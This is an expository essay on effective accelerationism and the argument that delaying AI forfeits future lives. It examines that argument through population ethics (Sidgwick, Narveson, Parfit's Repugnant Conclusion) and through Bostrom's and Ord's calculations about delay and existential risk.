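# Effective accelerationism and the argument that slowing AI costs future lives

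## The argument and the terms needed to assess it

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members hold that people should speed up technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), and should not restrain it. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. One argument for their view, the population-counting argument, is that if AI will let far more people live, and live well, then each year of delay means the loss of lives that nobody can recover, and slowing AI is a moral loss on a vast scale.

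The movement's name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of them fear that AI could end in catastrophe. Four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter on the new idea in May 2022. That month, one of them, who posts as Beff Jezos, announced it in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a group audio conversation in early 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that EA was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". The label spread faster than its inventors expected. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles.

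Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He had already founded Extropic, which Fortune (2023) described as a stealth startup in AI hardware. Verdon still speaks for the movement, as in Manifold's July 2026 interview *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which has one chapter headed "Accelerate or Die" and another on the debate over a pause.

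The word "accelerationism" is older than effective accelerationism and was first used by critics of capitalism and by their critics. Benjamin Noys coined it in 2010 as a hostile label. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to break through to a postcapitalist future. The British philosopher Nick Land, however, did not want to leave capitalism behind. His 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* begins by distinguishing negative from positive feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, correcting any drift from the set temperature. Capitalism, on Land's account, works by positive feedback, because commerce and industry stimulate each other and their growth escapes anyone's attempts to steer it. Land holds that capitalism has no purpose outside itself and that mankind is "its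 temporary host, not its master".

The founders of e/acc share Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they acknowledge him in a footnote, but they do not share his nihilism. Land describes a process that is indifferent to human welfare, while they promise that it will make civilisation greater and smarter. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, argues in *The No-Human Future* (2026) that people who expect technology to lift humanity close to paradise have got accelerationism wrong. Whoever is right about the term, the difference matters to the argument about future lives, because if growth has no purpose except more growth, the number of good lives it brings is no reason to want it.

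### What the founders claim, and what others claim for them

The nearest thing the movement has to a creed is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published in July 2022. They measure progress in physical terms. They want civilisation to become more intelligent and to capture more free energy, which is energy available to do work. They never add up the welfare of future people or estimate how many there will be. They come closest when they remark that "having more entities that consume free energy" is better, thermodynamically speaking, but that is a reason to want more living things whether or not their lives go well. They also warn that a static civilisation would forgo "huge potential benefits", but they don't say who would receive them.

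In the 2023 conversation, bayeslord explained this brevity by saying that he and Jezos were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they just put the principles out. Because the movement had written down little, its critics had little to attack, and anyone who wants to test the moral case for e/acc has to supply some of the steps.

In the same conversation, Andreessen said that society's main problem since the 1970s has been stagnation, and that the consequences include "all the gains in human welfare not happening". He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos answered, "Nailed it." This is an argument from the cost of delay, meaning the value lost because a benefit arrives later than it could have. The founders evidently liked this form of argument. The notes to an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen on which they debated AI safety list a chapter titled "Doomerism has an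 unpriced opportunity cost of upside". But Andreessen was talking about how well people live, and a claim about how many people will live is a further step. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 moves towards that step when it claims that slowing AI kills. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* contends that the manifesto only formalised what e/acc posters already believed.

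The calculation that adds up future lives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it in 2003, nineteen years before e/acc existed, and concluded that safety matters more than speed. Bayeslord, one of e/acc's founders, traced part of the movement's origin to a different Bostrom paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He read it as recommending worldwide surveillance under a world government, and he did not want to live in a panopticon. The population-counting argument for e/acc is therefore partly a reconstruction, because it joins Bostrom's calculation to a conclusion that the founders reached from physics, markets and a dislike of central control.

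### The premises

In steps, the reconstruction runs as follows.

1. The world is better if it contains more good lives.
2. Advanced AI will allow vastly more good lives than could exist without it.
3. Delaying AI forfeits some of those lives for good.
4. Nothing that people gain by the delay outweighs this loss.
5. So it is wrong to delay AI.

A reader could accept the first four lines and still reject the fifth, because "worse" and "wrong" mean different things. Utilitarianism connects them by holding that the right act is whichever one produces the greatest sum of welfare. A utilitarian doctor with a single dose of a drug gives it to the patient who will benefit most, and considers a promise to another patient only for its effects on welfare. Someone who thinks that promises, rights or consent matter in themselves can agree that a delay makes the world worse but deny that it wrongs anybody.

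Premise 1 requires a view about which outcomes are better, but not full utilitarianism. The usual candidate is the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, regardless of who has it or how many people share it. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with 5 units of welfare each, and another has 20 billion people with 3 units each. The totals are 50 billion and 60 billion units, so the total view ranks the second world higher, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first.

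The main rival to the total view is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, that is a loss on the total view, other things being equal, but not on the person-affecting view, because the decision was worse for nobody. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can therefore accept every prediction about AI and population in premises 2 and 3 and still deny that anything is lost when those future people never come to exist.

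Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might fund pandemic defences chiefly for the sake of the generations who would otherwise never be born. Longtermists often hold the total view too, but one can care a great deal about how well people live in the year 3000 without thinking that there ought to be more of them.

Premise 3 depends on an unstated assumption about how the future ends. Suppose the world supports 10 billion lives a century without advanced AI and 100 billion with it, and that civilisation must stop on a fixed date because usable energy runs out. Delaying AI by ten years then replaces a decade at the higher rate with a decade at the lower one, so 9 billion lives never happen. Now suppose instead that civilisation will last for a fixed span after AI arrives, whenever that is. The delay then postpones the period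 with AI by ten years but doesn't reduce the total number of lives. To justify the words "for good" in the premise, its defender therefore has to show that delay prevents lives rather than merely postponing them.

Discounting, which gives future benefits less weight the further off they are, changes this arithmetic. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its full value, so at 1 percent a year a life saved a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a life saved today. Many philosophers refuse to discount lives because they think a date is no reason for someone to matter less. The population-counting argument works only if they are right, or nearly so, because any steady positive rate eventually makes future lives count for almost nothing. Even with discounting, postponement loses some value.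 If the entire stream of benefits starts a year later, its present value at the same rate falls by about 1 percent, even though it includes the same people. A defender who discounts can therefore still claim that delay does some harm, but must give up most of the enormous numbers.

E/acc and effective altruism disagree on premise 4. People who favor delay mainly hope to reduce existential risk, the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Examples include an asteroid that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that never falls. To weigh a certain delay against an uncertain catastrophe, both sides generally use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, with nothing saved otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives.

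The more good lives AI would make possible, the more may be lost through delay, and the more would be lost through extinction. The argument therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, identifies the estimate of risk as the most significant difference between the two movements. It quotes Verdon's own estimate that artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental work) has a "zero or near zero probability" of causing existential catastrophe. If he is right, premise 4 is easy to defend as far as catastrophe is concerned, because a delay could do little to reduce a risk that is already close to zero. Anyone who doesn't accept his estimate needs another argument for the premise.

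The founders have another defence, though it is weaker on this point. Jezos argued in 2023 that accelerationists should embrace variance, by which he meant many competing experiments with a wide spread of results. He conceded that this brings "more potential for downside" but answered that it brings more upside as well. The reasoning is sound enough for companies, since rivals can learn from a firm that fails. No one would be left to learn from human extinction, so the case for variance holds only if existential risk is already small. The founders do not claim that nothing can go wrong with AI. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and bayeslord have repeatedly backed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human welfare. They object to using fear as the guide to how fast technology moves.

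### Three counts

People who say that slowing AI costs lives may have quite different lives in mind, and the figures are not interchangeable.

Some people use "future lives" to mean people alive now who will die of a disease before AI helps to cure it. Supporters of e/acc who liken a ban on AI to a ban on penicillin make this kind of claim. It doesn't depend on the total view or on guesses about the distant future, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives is worse off on any view. Roughly 60 million people die in the world each year, so even an AI that ended all death on arrival could save at most about that many people for each year sooner it arrived. The same people are also exposed to any risks that a faster schedule brings, so an assessment should count both the benefits and the risks to them.

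Others include artificial minds. Counting them requires accepting substrate neutrality, the view that a mind's moral standing does not depend on whether it runs on biology or on machines. It also requires that the machines have welfare. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of e/acc profess no particular allegiance to biology, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to need other substrates to reach the stars. Counting machines can make the future population far larger than human bodies alone would allow. It also complicates premise 4, because a future in which flourishing machines replace humanity may be very good on the total view, even though a reader concerned about human descendants would call it a catastrophe.

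The third count covers people who would have lived if AI had come sooner but who never exist because it came later. Their number can be far larger than the Earth's present population, and most of the argument's force comes from them. Their absence is a loss only if premise 1 is true.

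## From Sidgwick to Parfit: whether more happy people make a better world

Philosophers were debating premise 1, the claim that the world is better if it contains more good lives, more than a century before e/acc began. Henry Sidgwick, Jan Narveson and Derek Parfit did most to shape the debate. None of them was asking how fast AI should be developed, and the founders of e/acc reasoned from physics rather than from these philosophers' work. But anyone who uses the premise to condemn delay faces the problems these three found in it.

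In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge utilitarian Sidgwick pointed out that "the greatest happiness" is ambiguous once people can influence how many of them there will be. If average happiness stays the same, he thought it clear that utilitarians should want as many people as possible. The harder case is when more people means less happiness for each. His rule is to weigh what the added people gain against what everyone else loses, and to let the population grow until total happiness reaches its maximum. Total happiness is N × A, where N is the number of people and A is their average happiness.

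Suppose average welfare starts at 100 units and falls by 5 with every billion people. Nine billion people then have 55 units each, ten billion have 50, and eleven billion have 45. The totals are 495, 500 and 495 billion units, so Sidgwick would stop at ten billion. The tenth billion people add 50 billion units of their own and reduce everyone else's total by 45 billion, while the eleventh add 45 billion and reduce it by 50 billion. Someone who cared only about average welfare would object to each of these additions, because each lowers the average.

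Sidgwick's argument assumes that pleasures and pains fit on a single scale, and that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain, since most people act as if death were one of the worst evils. He also held that happiness has the same value whenever it occurs. However, he allowed that our effects on posterity are less certain, and that there may be no posterity to affect.

The economist John Quiggin thinks utilitarianism went wrong here. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (John Q, 2023), he argues that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about how a community should distribute its resources, and that utility is a construct for comparing distributions, not a quantity in people's heads that can be added up. If he is right, N × A measures nothing, so the total that delay is supposed to reduce in the population-counting argument does not exist.

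### Making people happy, or making happy people

The Canadian philosopher Narveson accepted the utilitarian rule but denied that it implies anyone should enlarge the population. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) reads the rule as "everyone should be as happy as possible". He takes this to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be. He imagines a king who promises his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average rises, but no one who heard the promise is any happier. Narveson thinks that parents who claim to increase the general happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake, because the child did not exist before and so has not become happier.

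In 1973 Narveson summed up his position in a slogan, quoted in Pummer's *Adding Happy People* (2016): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He had already concluded in his 1967 paper that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one with none.

Yet he also thinks it is wrong to have a child who will foreseeably be miserable. This looks inconsistent because, as he admits, if birth cannot make someone happier, it cannot make someone more miserable either. He replies that a couple who have a miserable child break the rule against leaving avoidable suffering in the world, because there is now a sufferer whom they could have spared. A couple who decline to have a happy child break no rule about promoting happiness, because there is nobody whose happiness they have neglected. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy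 People*, defends the same pair of judgements, which he calls the Procreation Asymmetry: there is strong moral reason not to create a life that will not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it will be worth living.

Most people find the asymmetry natural when they think about families, but it is much harder to accept as a way of ranking whole futures. If happy lives add nothing to a future's value and miserable lives reduce it, then a future with a trillion happy people and one miserable person is worse than an empty one, and it would be better if everyone stopped having children. Narveson's argument about rules doesn't commit him to these conclusions, because it concerns duties. But premise 1 is a claim about which world is better, so his argument doesn't refute it.

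Pummer rejects the asymmetry. He argues that if extra suffering makes the world worse wherever it occurs, extra happiness should make it better wherever it occurs. He imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on several Eden-like planets, with happy descendants, without harming anyone or requiring any sacrifice, and he thinks it would be wrong not to press it. He concludes that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Pummer is therefore making a population argument of his own, but for settling other planets rather than for hurrying. The argument depends largely on his judgement that no defence of the asymmetry has succeeded, which he states in a short essay without going through the attempts.

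Narveson has since moved some way towards him. In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson, who no longer considers himself a utilitarian, says that the existence of people leading good lives is normally good, and that this is some reason to have children. He still denies that being born benefits the children, or that anyone may compel others to have them. On this later view, something close to premise 1 is true, but the population-counting argument fails at the step from "worse" to "wrong".

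### Ten billion good lives against two trillion poor ones

Parfit, who taught at Oxford, accepted for the sake of argument that extra good lives have value and asked how much quality of life one should give up for them. This question led to the field's best-known problem, which he set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose world A has 10 billion people with 100 units of welfare each, and world Z has 2 trillion people with 1 unit each, where zero marks the point at which a life stops being worth living. A contains 1 trillion units and Z contains 2 trillion, so the total view ranks Z higher. It would do so for any population in Z above 1 trillion. If each life in Z had only a hundredth of a unit, Z would need a little over 100 trillion people to rank higher.

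The Repugnant Conclusion, as Parfit named it, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger possible population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) describes the people in Z, the larger population, as having nothing but "muzak and potatoes". They never suffer, but hardly anything good happens to them.

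Parfit thought it didn't matter that no planet could hold such a population, because we can judge a principle by whether it would rank Z first if Z were possible. He was more careful about cases that nobody can imagine, such as the "utility monster" in the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to utilitarianism. This creature gets so much happiness from resources that, on the utilitarian view, everyone else should be sacrificed to it. Parfit replied that we can't picture a life millions of times better than our own, so we can't use one to test a theory. A drab life is easy to picture, and for Z we need only suppose that there are very many of them.

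Giving up the total view doesn't remove the difficulty. Parfit asks us to compare A with A+, which has the same 10 billion people at 100 and another 10 billion at 50 on a continent that the first group has never reached. The extra people have lives well worth living and do no harm, and Parfit doubts that most of us could honestly say it would be better if they had never existed. So A+ is not worse than A. Now compare A+ with B, in which all 20 billion people have 80. Half of them gain 30 units and half lose 20, the total rises from 1.5 to 1.6 trillion, and the inequality disappears. B therefore seems better than A+. But if B is better than something that is not worse than A, B cannot be worse than A. Most people, looking at the two directly, think that it is. Parfit called this clash the Mere Addition Paradox. (The welfare figures here are illustrative; he used diagrams.)

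The same steps lead to Z in one jump. Adding another 1,990 billion people to A, at a tenth of a unit each, brings the total to 1,199 billion. Moving everyone to 1 then raises the total to 2,000 billion and makes everyone equal, which gives Z. The jump needs three assumptions. The first is that adding good lives that harm nobody doesn't make things worse. The second is that, of two populations of the same size, the one with both the higher average and the greater equality is better. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, takes this condition from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. The third is that "better than" is transitive, so that if one world is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. None of these assumptions is the total view, which supports the claim of Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant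 Conclusion*, that the problem isn't confined to total utilitarians.

Parfit kept trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* explains that Parfit came to think populations whose lives differ greatly in quality are often only imprecisely comparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If so, a long chain of steps, each to a population that is "not worse", need not end with one as good as the first. The single jump still shows that Z is not worse than A, but no longer that Z is better or just as good. Fanciullo argues that even this view has objectionable implications.

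### Different choices, different people

A person-affecting view seems to avoid this trouble, because nobody is worse off for never having lived. *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, presents Parfit's other famous problem, which challenges such views. He starts from the fact that who we are depends on when our parents conceived us. If they had waited a few months, they would have had a different child. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who is born.

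In *The Further Future* (1983), Parfit describes a community choosing between two energy policies, both safe for two centuries. The risky one gives a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Without the risky policy, these victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for them, nor was it worse for the people who enjoyed the higher standard of living. It was therefore worse for nobody, so a strict person-affecting view cannot explain what was wrong with it.

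A policy on AI would change who is born in the same way. If faster or slower development altered enough careers and marriages, almost nobody born a century later would exist on both paths. Under a strict person-affecting view, people alive today count, but those whom delay prevents from being born do not. Most complaints about a poorer distant future caused by haste would then fail too, provided that the people in it had lives worth living.

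It doesn't follow that premise 1 is true. In his late paper on future people, Parfit points out that we may doubt that it would be in itself better if more people existed, and still believe that, if more people are going to exist, it would be better if they were the ones with the better lives. The second belief is enough to condemn the risky policy, but it doesn't support having a larger population.

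### The price of the other views

Several theories lie between the total view and Narveson's neutrality. The average view ranks worlds by average welfare, so a larger population has no value in itself. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding it up, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. Variable-value views give each extra person less weight as the population grows. One simple version multiplies average welfare by 20N/(N + 10), where N is the population in billions. This factor rises with population but never reaches 20.

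The table applies them to A, to Z, and to a third world with 100 billion people at A's level of welfare. Scores are comparable only within a row and are in billions, except for the average view.

| View | A: 10 billion at 100 | Z: 2 trillion at 1 | 100 billion at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Average | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Critical level, c = 10 | 900 | −18,000 | 9,000 |
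| Variable value | 1,000 | 20 | 1,818 |

All three alternatives rank A above Z, but they also have consequences that are hard to accept. Kitcher notes in *Parfit's Puzzle* that, on the average view, a world of one or two very happy people can be better than a world of billions who are almost as happy.

On the critical-level view with c at 10, adding a life at welfare 5 makes the world worse, although the person living it is glad to be alive. Adding 30 million such people lowers the world's value by 150 million units, while adding one million people in torment at −100 lowers it by only 110 million. Adding the tormented people is therefore the better of the two on this view, an implication philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view has the same implication. Starting from A, adding 30 million people at 50 lowers the average by 0.15, while adding a million at −100 lowers it by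 only 0.02.

The average view also depends heavily on people whom the decision doesn't affect. If M people with average welfare b exist regardless, adding n people at welfare w changes the average by n(w − b)/(M + n). In effect b becomes a critical level, so whether a new child improves the world depends partly on how well people lived in the distant past. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that, if the background population is large enough and its average welfare is zero or less, both average and variable-value views bring back a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, if the background population is a quadrillion lives at welfare zero, adding the people of A raises the average to about 0.001, and adding the people of Z raises it to about 0.002, so the average view now ranks adding Z's people above adding A's.

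Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, proved that no way of ranking populations can avoid all of four unwelcome conclusions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) summarises the result. The first two are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. The third is that a population can be better than another of the same size despite having less total happiness and more inequality. The fourth is that it can be better than another of the same size even though every person in it is less happy. The proof shows that the principles ruling out these conclusions together produce a circle of populations, each of which has to be better than the next. A proposal such as *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) can be consistent with this, because a theory can avoid two of the four conclusions by accepting at least one of the others.

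The theorem makes the total view look less bad, though it doesn't establish which conclusion to accept. The total view accepts the first of the four and avoids the other three, which seem worse to many people.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, among them Ng, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, tried to reduce the influence of Parfit's problem on the field. They agree, for different reasons, that a theory which entails the conclusion may still be adequate. As a group, they do not endorse the conclusion or the total view. Some of them read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments that the conclusion is true. Others doubt that anyone can say what a life "barely worth living" is, or point out that theories which differ about Z may have the same implications for every choice people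 really face.

Some also distrust the intuition because people cannot grasp very large numbers. Parfit (2016) replied that we don't need to picture a trillion people to understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be enough. But Zuber and colleagues quote a 2017 paper in which he called it a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

Readers of *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary* (2021), an online post about the statement, complained that the statement was an appeal to authority. One asked how anyone knew that 30 equally prominent people would not sign the opposite. Dean Spears, one of the co-authors, replied that the paper takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary work. The critics are right that signatures prove nothing about Z, but the statement makes it harder to dismiss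 premise 1 just by naming the Repugnant Conclusion.

### How much support premise 1 has

Defenders of the population-counting argument expect AI to make lives both more numerous and better, so their argument doesn't depend on Z. The world to compare with A is the one in the last column, where ten times as many people live equally well. On the total view, that world is ten times as good as A. The same is true on the critical-level view if the new lives are above the critical level; if they were below it, each extra person would make the future worse. On the variable-value formula, the larger world is less than twice as good as A, and a further tenfold increase, to a trillion people, would add only about 9 percent. On the average view and Narveson's early view, the larger world is no better than A.

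Premise 1 therefore has fairly wide support if it means only that extra good lives make the world somewhat better when nobody loses. Pummer and the later Narveson both accept that much. But for extra lives to outweigh serious risks to people who already exist, their value has to keep growing in proportion to their number, into the trillions and beyond. Of the views in the table, only the total and critical-level views imply this.

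## 2003: Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by delay

If value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives, it matters how many there could be. Nick Bostrom tried to estimate that number in *Astronomical Waste*, a short 2003 paper in the journal *Utilitas*. He asked how many lives humanity forgoes for each second it delays settling other stars, and what a utilitarian should do about it. The paper is about technology in general, not AI in particular.

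"Astronomical Waste" opens with suns heating empty rooms and usable energy disappearing into black holes. Bostrom objects to this waste because the energy could have supported sentient beings with lives worth living, whereas the founders of e/acc treat capturing energy as progress in itself.

### From stars to lives per second

Bostrom bases his estimate on the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain roughly 10^13 stars and supposes that an average star could sustain about 10^10 human beings, which gives 10^23 people alive at any one time. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^23 fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^13, or thirty trillion, lives per second. Bostrom cautiously puts it at more than ten trillion. A figure of 100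 trillion is also attributed to him, but these inputs yield it only if the average life lasts 32 years.

Bostrom gets a far larger number by counting simulated people, whose minds would run on computers. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and another that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. One star could then run 10^25 minds and the whole supercluster 10^38, which is a million billion times the biological count. The loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, which he rounds to 10^29. He also mentions a speculative estimate of at least 10^46 lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. He sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, and no known technology comes close to that.

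These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10^23. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge, and that is true for his conclusion.

The thirty trillion lives per second of delay would be lost in the far future, not next week. Filling the supercluster would take tens of millions of years even at the speed of light, since the Virgo cluster alone is some 50 million light years away. Starting a second late delays the whole expansion by a second, which shortens the period between populating every star and the stars running down. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord interprets Bostrom this way in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He takes Bostrom to mean that faster progress brings forward humanity's growth to full size but doesn't change when the stars die.

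Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, since most people think it true of lives today, and lives in a civilisation able to settle a supercluster should be at least as good. He also assumes that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are happy, and that it doesn't matter when anyone lives. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure could accept these last two assumptions, and Bostrom thinks the loss would still be enormous if they were relaxed somewhat. Readers who doubt the total view because of the problems Parfit raised may disagree.

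### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Up to this point, the paper could be mistaken for an argument for accelerationism. By its estimate, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom admits that this seems to give utilitarians a reason to develop technology as urgently as possible, but he says the true lesson is different.

A utilitarian of this kind wants to maximise the expected number of good lives, which depends on both whether and when humanity settles the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His arithmetic is correct, since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, and a longer future would justify a longer delay.

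The general rule takes only a few lines. Let p be the probability that humanity survives to reach its full scale, T the number of years until a fixed end, and v the value of each year at full scale. Without a delay, the expected value of the future is p × v × T. A delay of d years leaves T − d years at full scale but raises the chance of survival to p + x, so the expected value becomes (p + x) × v × (T − d). The delay is worth having if

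x > p × d/(T − d).

When d is tiny compared with T, the right-hand side is very close to p × d/T. This is at most d/T, since p is a probability. A delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about d/T, the break-even risk reduction.

v cancels out because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. Even if the future could hold a thousand times more people than anyone had thought, the accelerationist case for haste over safety would be no stronger.

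Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and that a billion years at full scale follow if it does. The expected length of that future is 800 million years. A ten-year delay shortens it by 8 years. If people use the delay to raise the chance of survival to 80.1 percent, they add about a million expected years. An increase of only 8 parts in a billion would have been enough to offset the delay. On Bostrom's biological count, the delay loses about 10^22 expected lives, and the added safety gains about 10^27.

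Ord arrives at nearly the same rule by plotting the value of each year of humanity's future against time, so that the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress shifts the curve left, and delay shifts it right. If humanity spends most of a million-year future on a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as improving the chance of surviving the near term by one in a million. Ord thinks the safety improvement is much easier to achieve, because moving all of civilisation ahead by a year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

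Bostrom tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. He defines existential risk as a threat to the survival or potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. Matthew Barnett has since argued that an AI takeover would not be an astronomical waste.

Bostrom used his title phrase, "astronomical waste", for what is lost through delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers in effective altruism typically use it for what humanity would lose through extinction, as when Carl Shulman applies it to an asteroid strike. Accelerationists who use the phrase for losses from delay are therefore closer to Bostrom's definition, though they reject his advice.

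### How fast the universe slips out of reach

A slow civilisation loses distant galaxies as well as burning stars. The expansion of space is speeding up, so some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach for one that leaves later. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of a signal or ship travelling at the speed of light, all inside a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Each year, that radius shrinks by about one light year, measured against the background of galaxies, and about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach.

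Ord's answer to whether there is cause to rush is "Not really." Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but the sphere shrinks by only about one part in five billion of its volume each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and it would take 50 million years to lose 1 percent. The loss becomes large, at around 20 percent, only when delays approach a billion years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already used the one-in-five-billion figure to reject what he called "a grand strategy of haste".

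Stating the loss of three galaxies as a proportion of the total doesn't make it smaller, but it allows comparison with other ways of affecting the same galaxies. If waiting a year raised the chance of survival by one part in five billion, the expected gain would be about four galaxies, slightly more than the three lost by waiting. Ord makes the same comparison for better engines, where a year's extra research would justify the wait if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. On this measure, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure.

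These numbers depend on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord warns that his limits may not hold if cosmologists replace that account with a very different one.

Ord's paper also casts doubt on Bostrom's opening image of starlight wasted on empty rooms. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. If a future civilisation could release energy from matter more efficiently, for example by dropping it into black holes, the starlight wasted before it arrived would hardly matter. Waiting might even help, because the least energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. Ord suggests that the most lives could be lived in this cold, late era. He treats the trillionfold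 figure as an upper bound, since nobody knows whether reliable hardware could work at such temperatures and other physicists have questioned the strategy. But these lives would be simulated, like most of those in Bostrom's largest total, so if the strategy works, most of them don't depend on an early start.

### What would make delay expensive

The d/T rule depends on its assumptions, and some alternatives to them are quite plausible. The table starts from an 80 percent chance of survival and shows how many percentage points a ten-year delay would have to add to that chance to break even. It leaves out any value created during the ten years.

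| The future after AI | Points needed to repay ten years |
|---|---|
| Steady value, fixed end in 1 billion years | 0.0000008 |
| Steady value, fixed end in 1 million years | 0.0008 |
| Steady value, fixed end in 1,000 years | 0.8 |
| Steady value, fixed end in 100 years | 8.9 |
| Steady value without end, discounted at 1 percent a year | 8.4 |
| Value growing 2 percent a year until a distant fixed end | 17.5 |
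| Steady value for a fixed span, whenever AI arrives | 0 |

Bostrom's case for safety is weaker if humanity's future is short. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion, but humanity is not guaranteed either span. If civilisation survives the arrival of AI but then faces a 1 percent chance each year of ending in some other catastrophe, it can expect to last only about another century, and a ten-year delay would use up about a tenth of that. Bostrom's case therefore depends on the optimistic view that humanity can get past the present danger and then have a long and fairly secure future. Someone who thinks the danger will never let up has less reason to give up a decade for a small improvement in the odds now.

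Discounting has a similar effect. Bostrom says his argument allows for some discounting, but at a steady rate of 1 percent a year, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would justify about fifteen months of delay instead of ten million years.

The accelerationist's strongest argument rests on growth. If value rises by 2 percent a year for as long as the future lasts, a ten-year delay makes every later year about 18 percent less valuable than it would have been. But it's hard to see how such growth could continue. After 10,000 years of it, the world would be about 10^86 times as valuable as now. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at no more than about 10^23, so each star would have to hold 10^63 times the value of today's entire world. Once growth levels off, a ten-year delay loses ten years at the plateau, and the fraction lost is again d/T.

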